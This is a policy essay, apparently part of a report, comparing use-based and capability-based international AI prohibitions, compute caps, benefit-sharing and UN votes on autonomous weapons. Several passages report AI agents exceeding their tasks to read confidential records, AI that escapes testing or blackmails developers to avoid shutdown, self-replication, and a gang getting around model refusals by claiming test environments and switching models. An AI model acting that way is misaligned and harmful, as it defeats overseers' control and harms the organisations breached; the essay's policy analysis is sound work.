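In a treaty on limits, benefit-sharing means that countries accepting the limits get access to AI services, computing power, expertise or money. GovAI's 2025 report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* uses the term more broadly, for any effort to spread AI's benefits internationally, whether or not the recipients promise anything. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish three approaches, which would work quite differently under such limits.

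**Sharing resources** would give countries chips, data or training to build their own systems. This does the most for their independence, but it also spreads out the hardware that inspectors must monitor to enforce a cap. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, though someone else would then decide what is permitted.

**Sharing access** would let people use advanced models on the provider's servers for free or at low cost. It could start within weeks and wouldn't spread dangerous hardware. It would also be the easiest benefit to withdraw, because the provider could cut off a country during a trade dispute. Barbados has demanded the right to switch off any AI system it buys, but that right wouldn't stop a supplier from switching the system off.

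**Sharing profits** would give recipients money to spend as they liked. Under one version, the Windfall Clause, AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Governments can't budget for this money, since profits may never reach the agreed level.

Recipients have other reasons for doubt. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 but, by the OECD's count, did not do so until 2022. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread, so a recipient might have to choose a side. A country that has accepted a permanent limit also has little left to bargain with, as the NPT's members without nuclear weapons found after 1995.

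The UN's proposed fund is the most prominent current plan. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for $3 billion to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true of the very largest companies. Berliner Zeitung reports that the closing text of the Bridgetown summit, nine months later, set the same target for initial pledges but named no donors. A scheme for neighbouring countries to share chips was also only a proposal.

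Guterres presented the fund as help with development and didn't make it a reward for accepting limits. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have a separate scheme that is further along. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that it will start in five countries.

Three billion dollars is very little compared with the leaders' resources. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, it would buy some 96,000 H100s, or 0.6% of the world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI reports. Divided equally among the G77's members, it would give each about $23 million, enough for more than 700 chips. But those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, if that were the cap, in two to six weeks, although each country would still need electricity, buildings and engineers. Lower caps would therefore restrain more countries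 but also make equal access to hardware cheaper.

Donors could make their promise more believable by paying before the limits take effect. A treaty could also release recipients from the cap if the money stopped, which would give them the kind of leverage that the NPT's members lost in 1995. But if the cap did prevent disasters, a missed payment would put everyone at risk, including the countries that hadn't been paid.

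## Prohibiting uses and prohibiting capabilities

A government could support a ban on mass surveillance with AI but oppose a cap on computing power because it thinks the cap would hold its country back. The surveillance ban is a use-based prohibition, which limits what people or institutions may do with AI, whatever system they have. A police force that scored citizens would break the ban even if it used a cheap old model. A cap on computing power is a capability-based prohibition. Such prohibitions limit the building or release of systems above a stated level of ability or computing power, whatever their intended use, so a laboratory could break the cap by training an oversized model that it never used.

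Some bans cover what a system does by itself, such as copying itself to another computer without permission, rather than its uses or capabilities. These behaviour bans have to make someone answerable for a breach, usually the developer or operator, because one may happen without anyone intending it.

### Sorting the Global Call's examples

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists ten examples of possible red lines, six on "uses" and four on "behaviors". Sorting them by what would violate each ban groups them differently.

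| Example | The Call's heading | What would break the ban | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Use | Letting AI take launch decisions | Use |
| Autonomous weapons | Use | Deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use |
| Mass surveillance | Use | Watching or scoring a population with AI | Use |
| Human impersonation | Use | Deploying a system that passes for a person | Use or behaviour |
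| Children's safety | Use | Making abuse images, or manipulating minors | Use or behaviour |
| Superhuman persuasion | Use | Manipulating large populations with a system that out-persuades experts | Use and capability |
| Cyberattacks | Behaviour | Releasing, without controls, agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Capability |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying a system that helps people make them | Capability |
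| Self-replication | Behaviour | Building or deploying a system that can copy or greatly improve itself without authorisation | Capability or behaviour |
| Termination | Behaviour | Building a system that nobody can shut down at once | Capability |

Impersonation and children's safety are mixed because a chatbot may claim to be human, or manipulate a child, without anyone telling it to.

All four examples under "behaviors" restrict what people may build or release, so they are closer to capability bans. The Call explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which blurs the difference between what a system does and what it is able to do. That difference matters to countries that import AI, because a rule against misbehaving systems would barely affect honest users, while a rule against releasing capable systems could stop a developer from publishing a model that Kenyan firms would have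 downloaded for free.

### Persuasion, attack agents and self-replication

The persuasion example applies only if the system demonstrably exceeds human experts and someone uses it to manipulate large populations. A ministry could therefore send ten million manipulative messages from a mediocre model without breaking the rule. An importing country could see the campaign, but to prove a breach it would also have to test the model, which a foreign company may control. Dropping the capability condition would make the ban much easier to enforce. It would also expose the governing party's own election campaign to the ban, so some governments might prefer to keep the condition.

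The cyberattack example has elements of all three types, since it is titled "cyber malicious use", appears under behaviours and prohibits a release. At a minimum it would cover mass phishing tools that novices can use, agents that find unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, and agents that can carry out a complete attack on "hardened" critical infrastructure. Many targets are far less secure than that. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that agents got into Indian organisations through passwords and keys exposed in public code and configuration files. An agent that could rob a badly defended bank this way might fall below the Call's threshold. Lowering the threshold would protect such banks better, but it could also ban tools that security teams use to test their own networks.

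Self-replication is an even harder case. The Call would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". If this bans the capability, it forbids an agent that could rent a server and copy its own files there, even if it never does. If it bans only actual copying, it may be too late to undo the copying once an agent breaks the rule, since deleting one copy doesn't remove the others. A workable rule would probably require developers to test agents for the ability to replicate and block their access to their own files.

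Actual behaviour can also be evidence of capability. In *HRC63* (2026), a speech to the UN Human Rights Council, UN human rights chief Volker Türk said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "AI that is too powerful". Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, treats this as a capability threshold. It would be an unreliable one, because escape also depends on how well the developer built the barrier, and a fairly weak agent can get past a bad barrier.

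### From a one-sentence ban to a treaty

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". A laboratory that built such a system would break this ban even if it never released the system. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Nobody can confirm that a system meets this description until it exists, so a government enforcing the ban would need something inspectors can measure before then.

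Lifting the prohibition would require "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. Both conditions are minimums, so governments could keep the ban even if both were met. The statement doesn't specify who would declare a consensus or which public has to agree. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' polling of American adults, in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. If American opinion alone could end the ban, people in India and Kenya would have no say in a decision that might kill them, but requiring every country's public to agree would let any one country keep the ban in place forever.

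Scher and colleagues present their draft treaty as one possible form of such a prohibition. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so they limit the computation used in training instead. Older models are a problem for this approach because, by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 had already exceeded the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download. The treaty would allow continued use of these models but forbid training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

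The treaty would allow training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse. A university in Dhaka that wanted to train a Bengali model with 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP would therefore have to submit all its code and data for review and admit the inspectors. The treaty's technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption.

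The halt could last decades. Conditions for ending it might include a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. Public support isn't one of the conditions, though world leaders could add others, such as requirements on unemployment.

A 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, gives other members a larger role. They would all meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and an international agency could lift it on "compelling evidence" that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But the draft would also prohibit possessing and using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hospital that had downloaded such a model would have to delete it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025)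 compares several proposals and finds thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This ten-thousandfold range suggests that the thresholds are largely guesses.

### A break-in at a bank in Nepal

Nepal depends on foreign companies for frontier AI, and its people increasingly pay by phone. Nepali Times' *Is your money safe when banks go AI?* reports that QR code payments nearly doubled in a year, to 326 million. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a Kathmandu bank's computer systems, reads customers' records and sends out payments. Criminals may have sent it, or a foreign developer may have lost control of it during a test.

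Both kinds of intrusion have happened in India. In October 2026 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, said AI developers had disclosed that their agents exceeded their assigned tasks and read confidential records at several organisations. The following month CERT-In described AI-assisted attacks that had led to unauthorised payments at financial firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). CERT-In didn't identify the attackers.

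Three possible bans would divide the work very differently:

| | No one may use AI to break into a bank | No agent may enter systems outside its task | No one may train a model above a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must change behaviour | Criminals and their suppliers | Developers and others who run agents | Frontier developers and owners of large chip clusters |
| Who verifies | Nepal's banks and police, with foreign help | Developers, auditors and regulators where the agents run | Mostly American and Chinese inspectors |
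| Who pays | The bank, its customers and the Nepali state | Mainly developers | The United States and China for the treaty body; developers in lost business |
| What Nepal can enforce alone | Arrests at home and security rules for banks | Rules for agents that run in Nepal | A ban on training at home, which hardly anyone there could attempt |

The use ban would add little to Nepali law, since robbing a bank is already a crime. Its main benefit would be cooperation from other countries' police. Recent attacks on at least seven South Korean financial institutions suggest that Nepal would need a lot of it. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that investigators linked the internet addresses involved to at least 12 countries. If a developer's test agent had got into the bank's systems without anyone intending it, nobody would have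 used AI to attack the bank, so the ban wouldn't apply unless it also covered negligence.

Domestic rules also have limits. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* notes that Indian organisations must report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. But none of the organisations that the developers' agents entered noticed the intrusions. India learned of them only because the developers chose to report them.

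A ban on behaviour suits the case of the stray test agent much better. CERT-In advised developers to isolate their tests, stop any agent that touches an outside system and let an independent person shut it down, according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*. CERT-In could only recommend these steps. OpenAI took several weeks to tell even Australia, a rich country, about the breach of its health database, and the warning went to a public email address. After criticism, OpenAI changed its rules so that victims would be told quickly. Nepal has less influence than Australia over an American company, so it has more to gain from a treaty that makes prompt notification compulsory.

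A cap on new training would not affect models that criminals can already use. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* describes a gang that used two American models and a Chinese one against Latin American financial institutions. The gang claimed to be working in test environments and switched models when one refused. Anthropic cut off the gang's access to Claude, which no Latin American government could have done by itself. The evidence comes from one security startup, and Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* notes that the figure of more than 400 institutions counts targets, not confirmed breaches. A cap might still prevent worse attacks, if larger models could find flaws that even well-run banks couldn't fix in time.

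### Why use bans may appeal more

Use bans address harms that people in developing countries already know, such as fraud and police tracking of protesters, so people can see the point of them without a forecast about superintelligence. A use ban can also apply equally to every state, whereas the Scher treaty gives two governments powers that the rest lack. Use bans leave development open, so the university in Dhaka could train a Bengali model of any size. These are good reasons to expect more support for use bans than for capability bans, though governments' votes are better evidence of what they want.

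Even if a ban on mass surveillance applied equally to all governments, some would lose nothing, while a repressive one could lose one of its main means of staying in power. Türk named Angola and Myanmar, both G77 members, alongside Serbia as countries where digital surveillance is an increasingly powerful tool of repression. Their rulers could accept a compute cap without giving up any of that surveillance, but a surveillance ban would restrict their own police. Bans on particular uses of AI may therefore appeal more to people in developing countries than to some of the governments that negotiate for them.

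UNESCO's 2021 recommendation opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it isn't binding, so even a repressive government could support it without changing much. The Global Call's workshops may also have neglected the subject. The campaign says the same six dangers came up at every workshop, and mass surveillance isn't one of them. The participants may have concentrated on catastrophes, or on prohibitions that governments seemed likely to accept.

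Use bans also do little about loss of control, because an AI system that escapes has no user to punish. But some, such as a ban on AI in nuclear command, would limit the damage that an escaped system could do.

Checking compliance with a ban on a use is often difficult. A government could hide an AI nuclear launch system inside classified software, and the attackers in India's November cases sent money through normal approval procedures without raising an alert. Some uses are easier to detect because people can see cameras and fraud victims complain. Governments can often discover a forbidden use after it has hurt someone, but that is too late if the harm is a nuclear launch or a pandemic.

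### The case for limiting capabilities

Training a frontier model is easier to detect than most uses because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. Inspectors would therefore have far fewer places and people to watch than police trying to catch everyone who misuses a model, and they could act without proving what a developer intended.

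The main advantage of a limit on training is timing. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. Scher and colleagues argue that this would require more invasive measures, and it would be close to impossible if the developer had published the model. A limit on training also addresses loss of control, since a system that nobody has built can't escape. Nepal would benefit without having to train specialist investigators.

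Computation is an imperfect measure of danger, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance could make a model below the cap dangerous with little warning. This is partly why their treaty restricts research, although they admit that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea".

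Enforcing these restrictions would mean tracking researchers and concentrating chips in monitored sites, and an authoritarian government could abuse both measures. Scher and colleagues reply that, without a treaty, control over superintelligence might rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". This is a strong argument if superintelligence is near, but it is less reassuring for computer scientists in a country like Myanmar, where the government would gain an internationally approved reason to monitor them.

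A cap would also not address most present harms, because facial recognition and fraud don't need a frontier model. Countries that import AI would have little control over the cap. Türk asked for the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains, "at a minimum", to agree on red lines, and Nepal is unlikely to count as one of them.

A single treaty could combine several kinds of ban, which would give importing countries something to bargain for. Miotti's draft includes a hotline between leaders and a duty on developers to report evidence of dangerous AI development. Nepal could ask for a similar duty to warn the victims of a break-in, in return for supporting a cap. The warnings would help its banks immediately, even if the cap were set at the wrong level.

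## Which prohibitions developing countries have supported

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and three groups of developing countries have called for a treaty in their own declarations. These votes and declarations are better evidence of what the governments will support than guesses about what should appeal to them, though voting for a non-binding resolution requires very little of a government.

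### Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown

In February 2023 Costa Rica's government and a local NGO, FUNPADEM, held the first conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments on autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* reports that the resulting Belén Communiqué describes meaningful human control as "paramount" and calls for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty. Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but it roughly means that a person understands what a weapon will do and can stop it. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* reports that 33 states endorsed the communiqué. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* counts 29 states from the region at the conference, so a few apparently endorsed it without attending.

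The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a more specific declaration in Port of Spain that September. Its members want a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, and weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons". The treaty would regulate all other autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), members also worried about criminals obtaining these weapons and about police and border guards using them.

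Sierra Leone's government hosted a regional conference of the West African bloc ECOWAS in Freetown in April 2024, as Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) reports. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), member states committed to supporting urgent talks on a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations on autonomous weapons. They expected these weapons to become easy to copy, and blamed poor regulation of the arms trade for worsening the region's conflicts. According to an interview published by Inter Press Service, they also hoped to stop the most militarised countries from becoming even more dominant, which reverses the lock-in argument because the limit would hold back the leading countries.

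Foreign campaigners helped to arrange at least one of these meetings. CARICOM (2023) describes the Port of Spain conference as a joint initiative of its crime and security agency, the Trinidadian attorney general's office, Soka Gakkai International (a Japanese Buddhist organisation) and Stop Killer Robots. Stop Killer Robots, founded in 2013, is a coalition of more than 270 civil society organisations in over 70 countries. The campaigners may well have influenced the wording, but the passages on gangs, borders and smuggled arms look more like the concerns of governments with those problems.

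### How countries voted at the UN

The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, votes on each text before the full Assembly does. Attendance varies, so committee votes are best compared with other committee votes. The totals come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

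| Vote | For | Against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | A report on states' views |
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | The same |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | Informal consultations in New York |
| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | Finish the elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | The same |
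| Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiations on rules |

Support has barely grown since 2023, but governments are now voting for a much stronger request. In 2023 they asked the secretary-general for a report, and in October 2026 they asked for negotiations.

In every region, only a few governments opposed the resolutions or abstained:

| UN regional group | November 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
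| Africa | Against: Mali, Niger | Against: Burundi |
| Asia-Pacific | Against: India. Abstained: China, Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, UAE | Against: North Korea. Abstained: China, Iran, Saudi Arabia |
| Latin America and Caribbean | None | Abstained: Argentina, Nicaragua |
| Eastern Europe | Against: Belarus, Russia | Against: Belarus, Russia. Abstained: Poland |
| Western Europe and others, with the United States | Abstained: Israel, Türkiye | Against: Israel, United States. Abstained: Türkiye |

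The table leaves out countries that didn't vote, including 16 in December 2025. Seven of the roughly 60 UN members outside the G77 opposed the December 2025 text or abstained, so at least about 110 of the 164 votes in favour must have come from G77 countries. That is more than four fifths of the group. Ten of the text's 21 sponsors named in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) are also G77 countries, including Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka, Kiribati and Tonga.

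A country's position can change with its government. Argentina took part in the Belén conference but abstained in December 2025, after President Javier Milei had moved its foreign policy closer to Washington's. The United States supported the 2023 text and opposed the 2025 one. In October 2026 North Korea was the only G77 member among the five opponents.

Fewer states support the stronger commitments. In May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted more than 120 states that had publicly affirmed the need for a treaty, about 45 fewer than had voted for the latest resolution. By September 2026, over 70 of the 128 parties to the weapons convention under which the Geneva talks take place had accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, Brazil had spoken for 42 states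 that took this position.

### India and other sceptics

India was the most important developing country to vote against the 2023 resolution. It was also the only country to oppose two of the paragraphs, one affirming that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons and the other expressing concern about an arms race. India probably accepts that the law covers these weapons. It also voted against a paragraph on a Human Rights Council resolution, so it may have objected to bringing human rights into a discussion of weapons. Its diplomats have long argued that a binding treaty is premature and that the Geneva experts are the right people to discuss the subject.

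India was not among the countries that opposed or abstained in the December 2025 vote, so it either voted yes or did not vote. It did not necessarily support a treaty. Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, the Austrian tabloid Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) named India, the United States, Russia and Israel as blocking binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), written after the conference, named the other three but not India.

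Just Security notes that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that India helped to found, has also promoted a binding treaty. A bloc's position can therefore obscure its largest member's doubts, and a count based on such statements would have misclassified India in 2023.

Iran said it abstained in 2023 because the text didn't define lethal autonomous weapons clearly, brought in human rights unnecessarily and mentioned a conference that had excluded some states. Russia argued more broadly that such weapons can make fewer errors than human operators, and it opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. Mali and Niger gave no reasons in the committee's published summary, but both had military governments that were moving closer to Russia.

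### What the Geneva conference decided in November 2026

Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined four rich countries in proposing that the conference open negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Nearly 100 of the 128 parties wanted binding rules. But the parties decide by consensus, and Russian objections over procedure forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings that week.

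The compromise came after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate". Governments therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was "still open", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

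The sceptics had been more flexible about content. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that all 128 parties agreed in September on a text defining these weapons. The draft they considered that week combined prohibitions with regulations and recognised the need for human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). If the agreed text kept that structure, Russia and the United States could accept a description of what to prohibit without committing to negotiate a treaty.

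### UNESCO's sentence on surveillance

The widest agreement on any AI prohibition is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." All UNESCO members adopted it by acclamation in November 2021, though the United States and Israel were not members at the time.

The sentence contains no exception for the police or national security. But the Recommendation doesn't define mass surveillance, so a government that watches a whole city through cameras can say it is looking only for criminals. The word "should" also makes the sentence advice. The Recommendation was adopted by acclamation, so no government had to record a vote, and some may simply have seen no reason to object.

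Members are supposed to report on what they have done, and dozens of countries have worked with UNESCO to assess their laws, skills and infrastructure. Such an assessment can show that a country has no data protection law, but it doesn't examine how the police use their cameras.

Other evidence suggests that many states comply poorly with the Recommendation. In an index for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Steven Feldstein found that governments in at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance in 2019. The count rose to 97 of 179 in the 2022 edition. Part of the rise may come from better information, and the index includes lawful uses such as finding a stolen car. But nothing in it suggests that governments stopped buying these tools after adopting the Recommendation.

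Iran is a clearer case. In 2023, less than two years after the Recommendation was adopted, its police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who broke the headscarf law. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that the authorities were using facial recognition and drones to do this. Iran hasn't renounced the Recommendation, and UNESCO can't punish Iran.

### Bans in national law

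A ban in national law is better evidence of a government's preferences than support for a UNESCO text, because courts can apply the ban to the government's own police. Few developing countries have passed such bans, and most of the bans have exceptions.

Brazil's AI bill passed the Senate in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had still not voted on it at the end of 2025. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill has to go back to the Senate. The Senate's version would ban manipulative systems that cause harm, social scoring by public authorities, autonomous weapons and the prediction of crimes from people's personality traits. It would also ban live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people and arresting fugitives. São Paulo already has a large camera network for these purposes, which the bill would not make the city's police switch off,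 though it might make them justify it.

In September 2025, Peru issued rules under its 2023 AI law that prohibit, among other things, mass surveillance without a legal basis and autonomous lethal systems in civilian settings. The surveillance ban is limited, because a parliament can create a legal basis by passing a law. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, prohibits using AI to deceive people in seriously harmful ways or to exploit vulnerable groups, which restricts fraudsters more than the state.

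All three countries ban AI for particular purposes, and none limits the computing power used in training. They have few or no companies that could train a frontier model. Peru's legislature has little reason to cap training that nobody in Peru can do, so the absence of a cap doesn't show that Peru would reject one in a treaty.

### Four explanations that overlap

Comparing the 110 governments that supported these bans with the five G77 governments that signed the Norwegian-Finnish Call at its launch exaggerates the difference in support. The Assembly put its text before all 193 members, while some governments may never have been invited to sign the Call.

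Countries that want a weapon are much less willing to prohibit it. Just Security named ten countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons in early 2023. Six of the ten opposed that year's committee text or abstained, compared with seven of the other 183 UN members, and the numbers were the same in December 2025. The list isn't complete and its compilers campaign for a treaty, but the gap is too large for a few omissions to explain.

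Votes on landmines are further evidence that a government's support for a ban depends partly on what the ban would require of it. Egypt and Cuba both supported a ban on autonomous weapons, which required nothing of their armies, but abstained on the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Egypt voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023, saying that an algorithm must never be in full control of decisions to kill. It abstained on the mine treaty the same day, partly because countries with long borders may need mines. Cuba, a sponsor of the 2025 text on autonomous weapons, said that it retained the right to use mines against a hostile United States.

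The coalition against autonomous weapons may not last. Armed drones are getting cheaper, and Türkiye, which exports them to several African countries, abstained in both votes. If the Freetown conference was right that autonomous weapons will be easy to copy, by 2028 more governments will have something to lose from a prohibition.

A ban on uses seems to attract support more easily than a cap, but it doesn't always win wide support. In December 2025 the Assembly also voted on a new resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. Almost no developing country has nuclear weapons, so the demand would have restricted almost none of them. Yet only 118 countries voted for it, with nine against and 44 abstaining. The opponents included four nuclear-armed Western countries and Russia, but also Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

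The distinction between restricting uses and restricting capabilities is also not clear-cut. The CARICOM declaration would ban weapons "designed" to apply force against people, so a company could break the rule before any army used its product. Caribbean governments have therefore supported a limit on what people may build, although the declaration, unlike a compute cap, defines the forbidden systems by their purpose.

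By May 2014, only five states had called for a ban on autonomous weapons: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. Human Rights Watch counted 30 in 2020, and by 2025 more than 120 wanted a treaty of some kind. Public campaigning for limits on frontier AI began only in 2023, so it is about as old as the Stop Killer Robots campaign was in 2016. The new nuclear command text may also have had less support because governments had less time to form a view.

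The choice of forum affects what a majority can achieve more than it affects what governments want. Several Caribbean states are not parties to the weapons convention, so they can't vote in Geneva, but they could help write a declaration in Port of Spain. The Assembly, unlike the Geneva talks, can also act by majority vote. The forum can still change some votes. Egypt objected that states had developed the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside the UN, and a frontier AI treaty that began in Paris or Oslo could meet the same objection.

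Of the four explanations, cost has the best evidence, because the landmine votes let us compare how the same governments treated two bans. Age, form and forum are harder to separate, because frontier limits are newer than the proposed ban on autonomous weapons, restrict capabilities, and have mostly come from invitation-only meetings. An Assembly vote on a high cap that bound only the largest developers would help separate the explanations, since it would keep the form of the ban while removing most of the cost and the problem of invitations.

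### Wording, access clauses and vagueness

The texts with wide support differ greatly in how much they demand:

| Text | Strongest demand | Support |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | No use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | All members |
| Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Informal exchanges in Geneva | 167 for, 5 against |
| Committee resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163 for, 5 against |
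| Assembly resolution on nuclear command, December 2025 | Human control over systems that include AI | 118 for, 9 against |
| Norwegian-Finnish Call, September 2026 | Mandatory testing before release | 20 states at launch |

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI without a vote. The United States proposed it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution covers only non-military AI, and most of it concerns development and closing the digital divide. But it also calls on states to stop using systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", which is close to a use-based prohibition.

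Governments evidently didn't mind a prohibition in a text about access, but it is less clear that they needed the access clauses to support it. In Freetown, ECOWAS members noted that AI could support growth "if equitably developed and shared", but only in the preamble, and all their commitments concerned weapons. The Belén and CARICOM demands contain little about access. A ban on autonomous weapons doesn't deprive a health ministry of anything it could use, so there was no loss to compensate. The Norwegian-Finnish Call includes language on access, but few developing countries signed it at the launch. Promises of access probably matter most when a limit might deny a country something useful and the promise comes with funding.

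Vague wording seems to do more to win support for a prohibition. Governments could agree on "mass surveillance" and "meaningful human control" without settling what either term covers. A compute cap needs a number, so a finance ministry can work out what it would forbid. Campaigners could put off choosing the number to win signatures, much as the Global Call's organisers endorsed no specific red line, but governments would have to choose one before inspectors could enforce the cap.

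### What rewording can and can't change

Surveys provide little evidence on how the wording of a ban affects support for it in developing countries. None of the multi-country surveys discussed earlier compared different wordings, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi took place in the United States and Britain. Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about autonomous weapons around the end of 2020 and found that about six in ten opposed their use. India was an exception, with more people in favour than against, which matches its government's caution about a ban. But Ipsos asked everyone the same question, so the poll can't show whether different wording would have changed their answers.

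In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, which suggests that the way a cap is described might affect support for it. A similar study in Kenya or Indonesia could randomly assign people to read one of three descriptions of the same cap: that it prevents human extinction, that it stops a few foreign companies from endangering everyone, or that it protects banks and hospitals from rogue agents. Campaigners would know that the description matters if support differed by 20 points, but would have to consider changing the rule if support hardly moved.

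Campaigners can change the reason they give for a rule without being dishonest. Caribbean governments cited crime and border security alongside the ethics of letting machines kill, and the proposed treaty stayed the same. The Freetown argument about military dominance would suit a cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would restrict those in the lead first, but using it to support a cap at 10²³ FLOP would be misleading.

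Other changes alter the substance of a prohibition, even though they look like reframing. Most governments would accept a ban on using AI to attack power grids more easily than a ban on training models above a certain size, but the first ban would let laboratories keep training ever larger models. Exempting developing countries from a size cap would probably persuade more of them to join, but it might also attract companies looking for somewhere to train larger models. The progress of Stop Killer Robots involved such a change. The 30 states that backed it in 2020 wanted a ban, while many of the 120 that came later supported a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others.

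The Geneva conference won the support of every party, including those that don't want a treaty, by replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate". No party is obliged to accept a treaty in 2028.

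## How small and vulnerable states led on nuclear weapons and climate

The Caribbean and West African governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons are far weaker than the states resisting one, but weak states have won agreements over the objections of stronger ones before. Many of these weak states are small island developing states, a UN category of small, mostly island countries with particular economic and environmental vulnerabilities. Since 1990, small island developing states have influenced the wording of climate and nuclear agreements far more than their size would suggest, but they have had much less effect on what large polluters and nuclear powers do.

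### Moral leadership, borrowed power and votes

Moral leadership is influence that comes from being seen to suffer a harm one did not cause. Most of Kiribati lies only a few metres above the sea, and the country has emitted almost none of the gases that are making the sea rise. Its president therefore has an authority that France's president lacks when asking the United States to cut emissions. But such influence works only on an audience that knows about the harm and minds being blamed for it.

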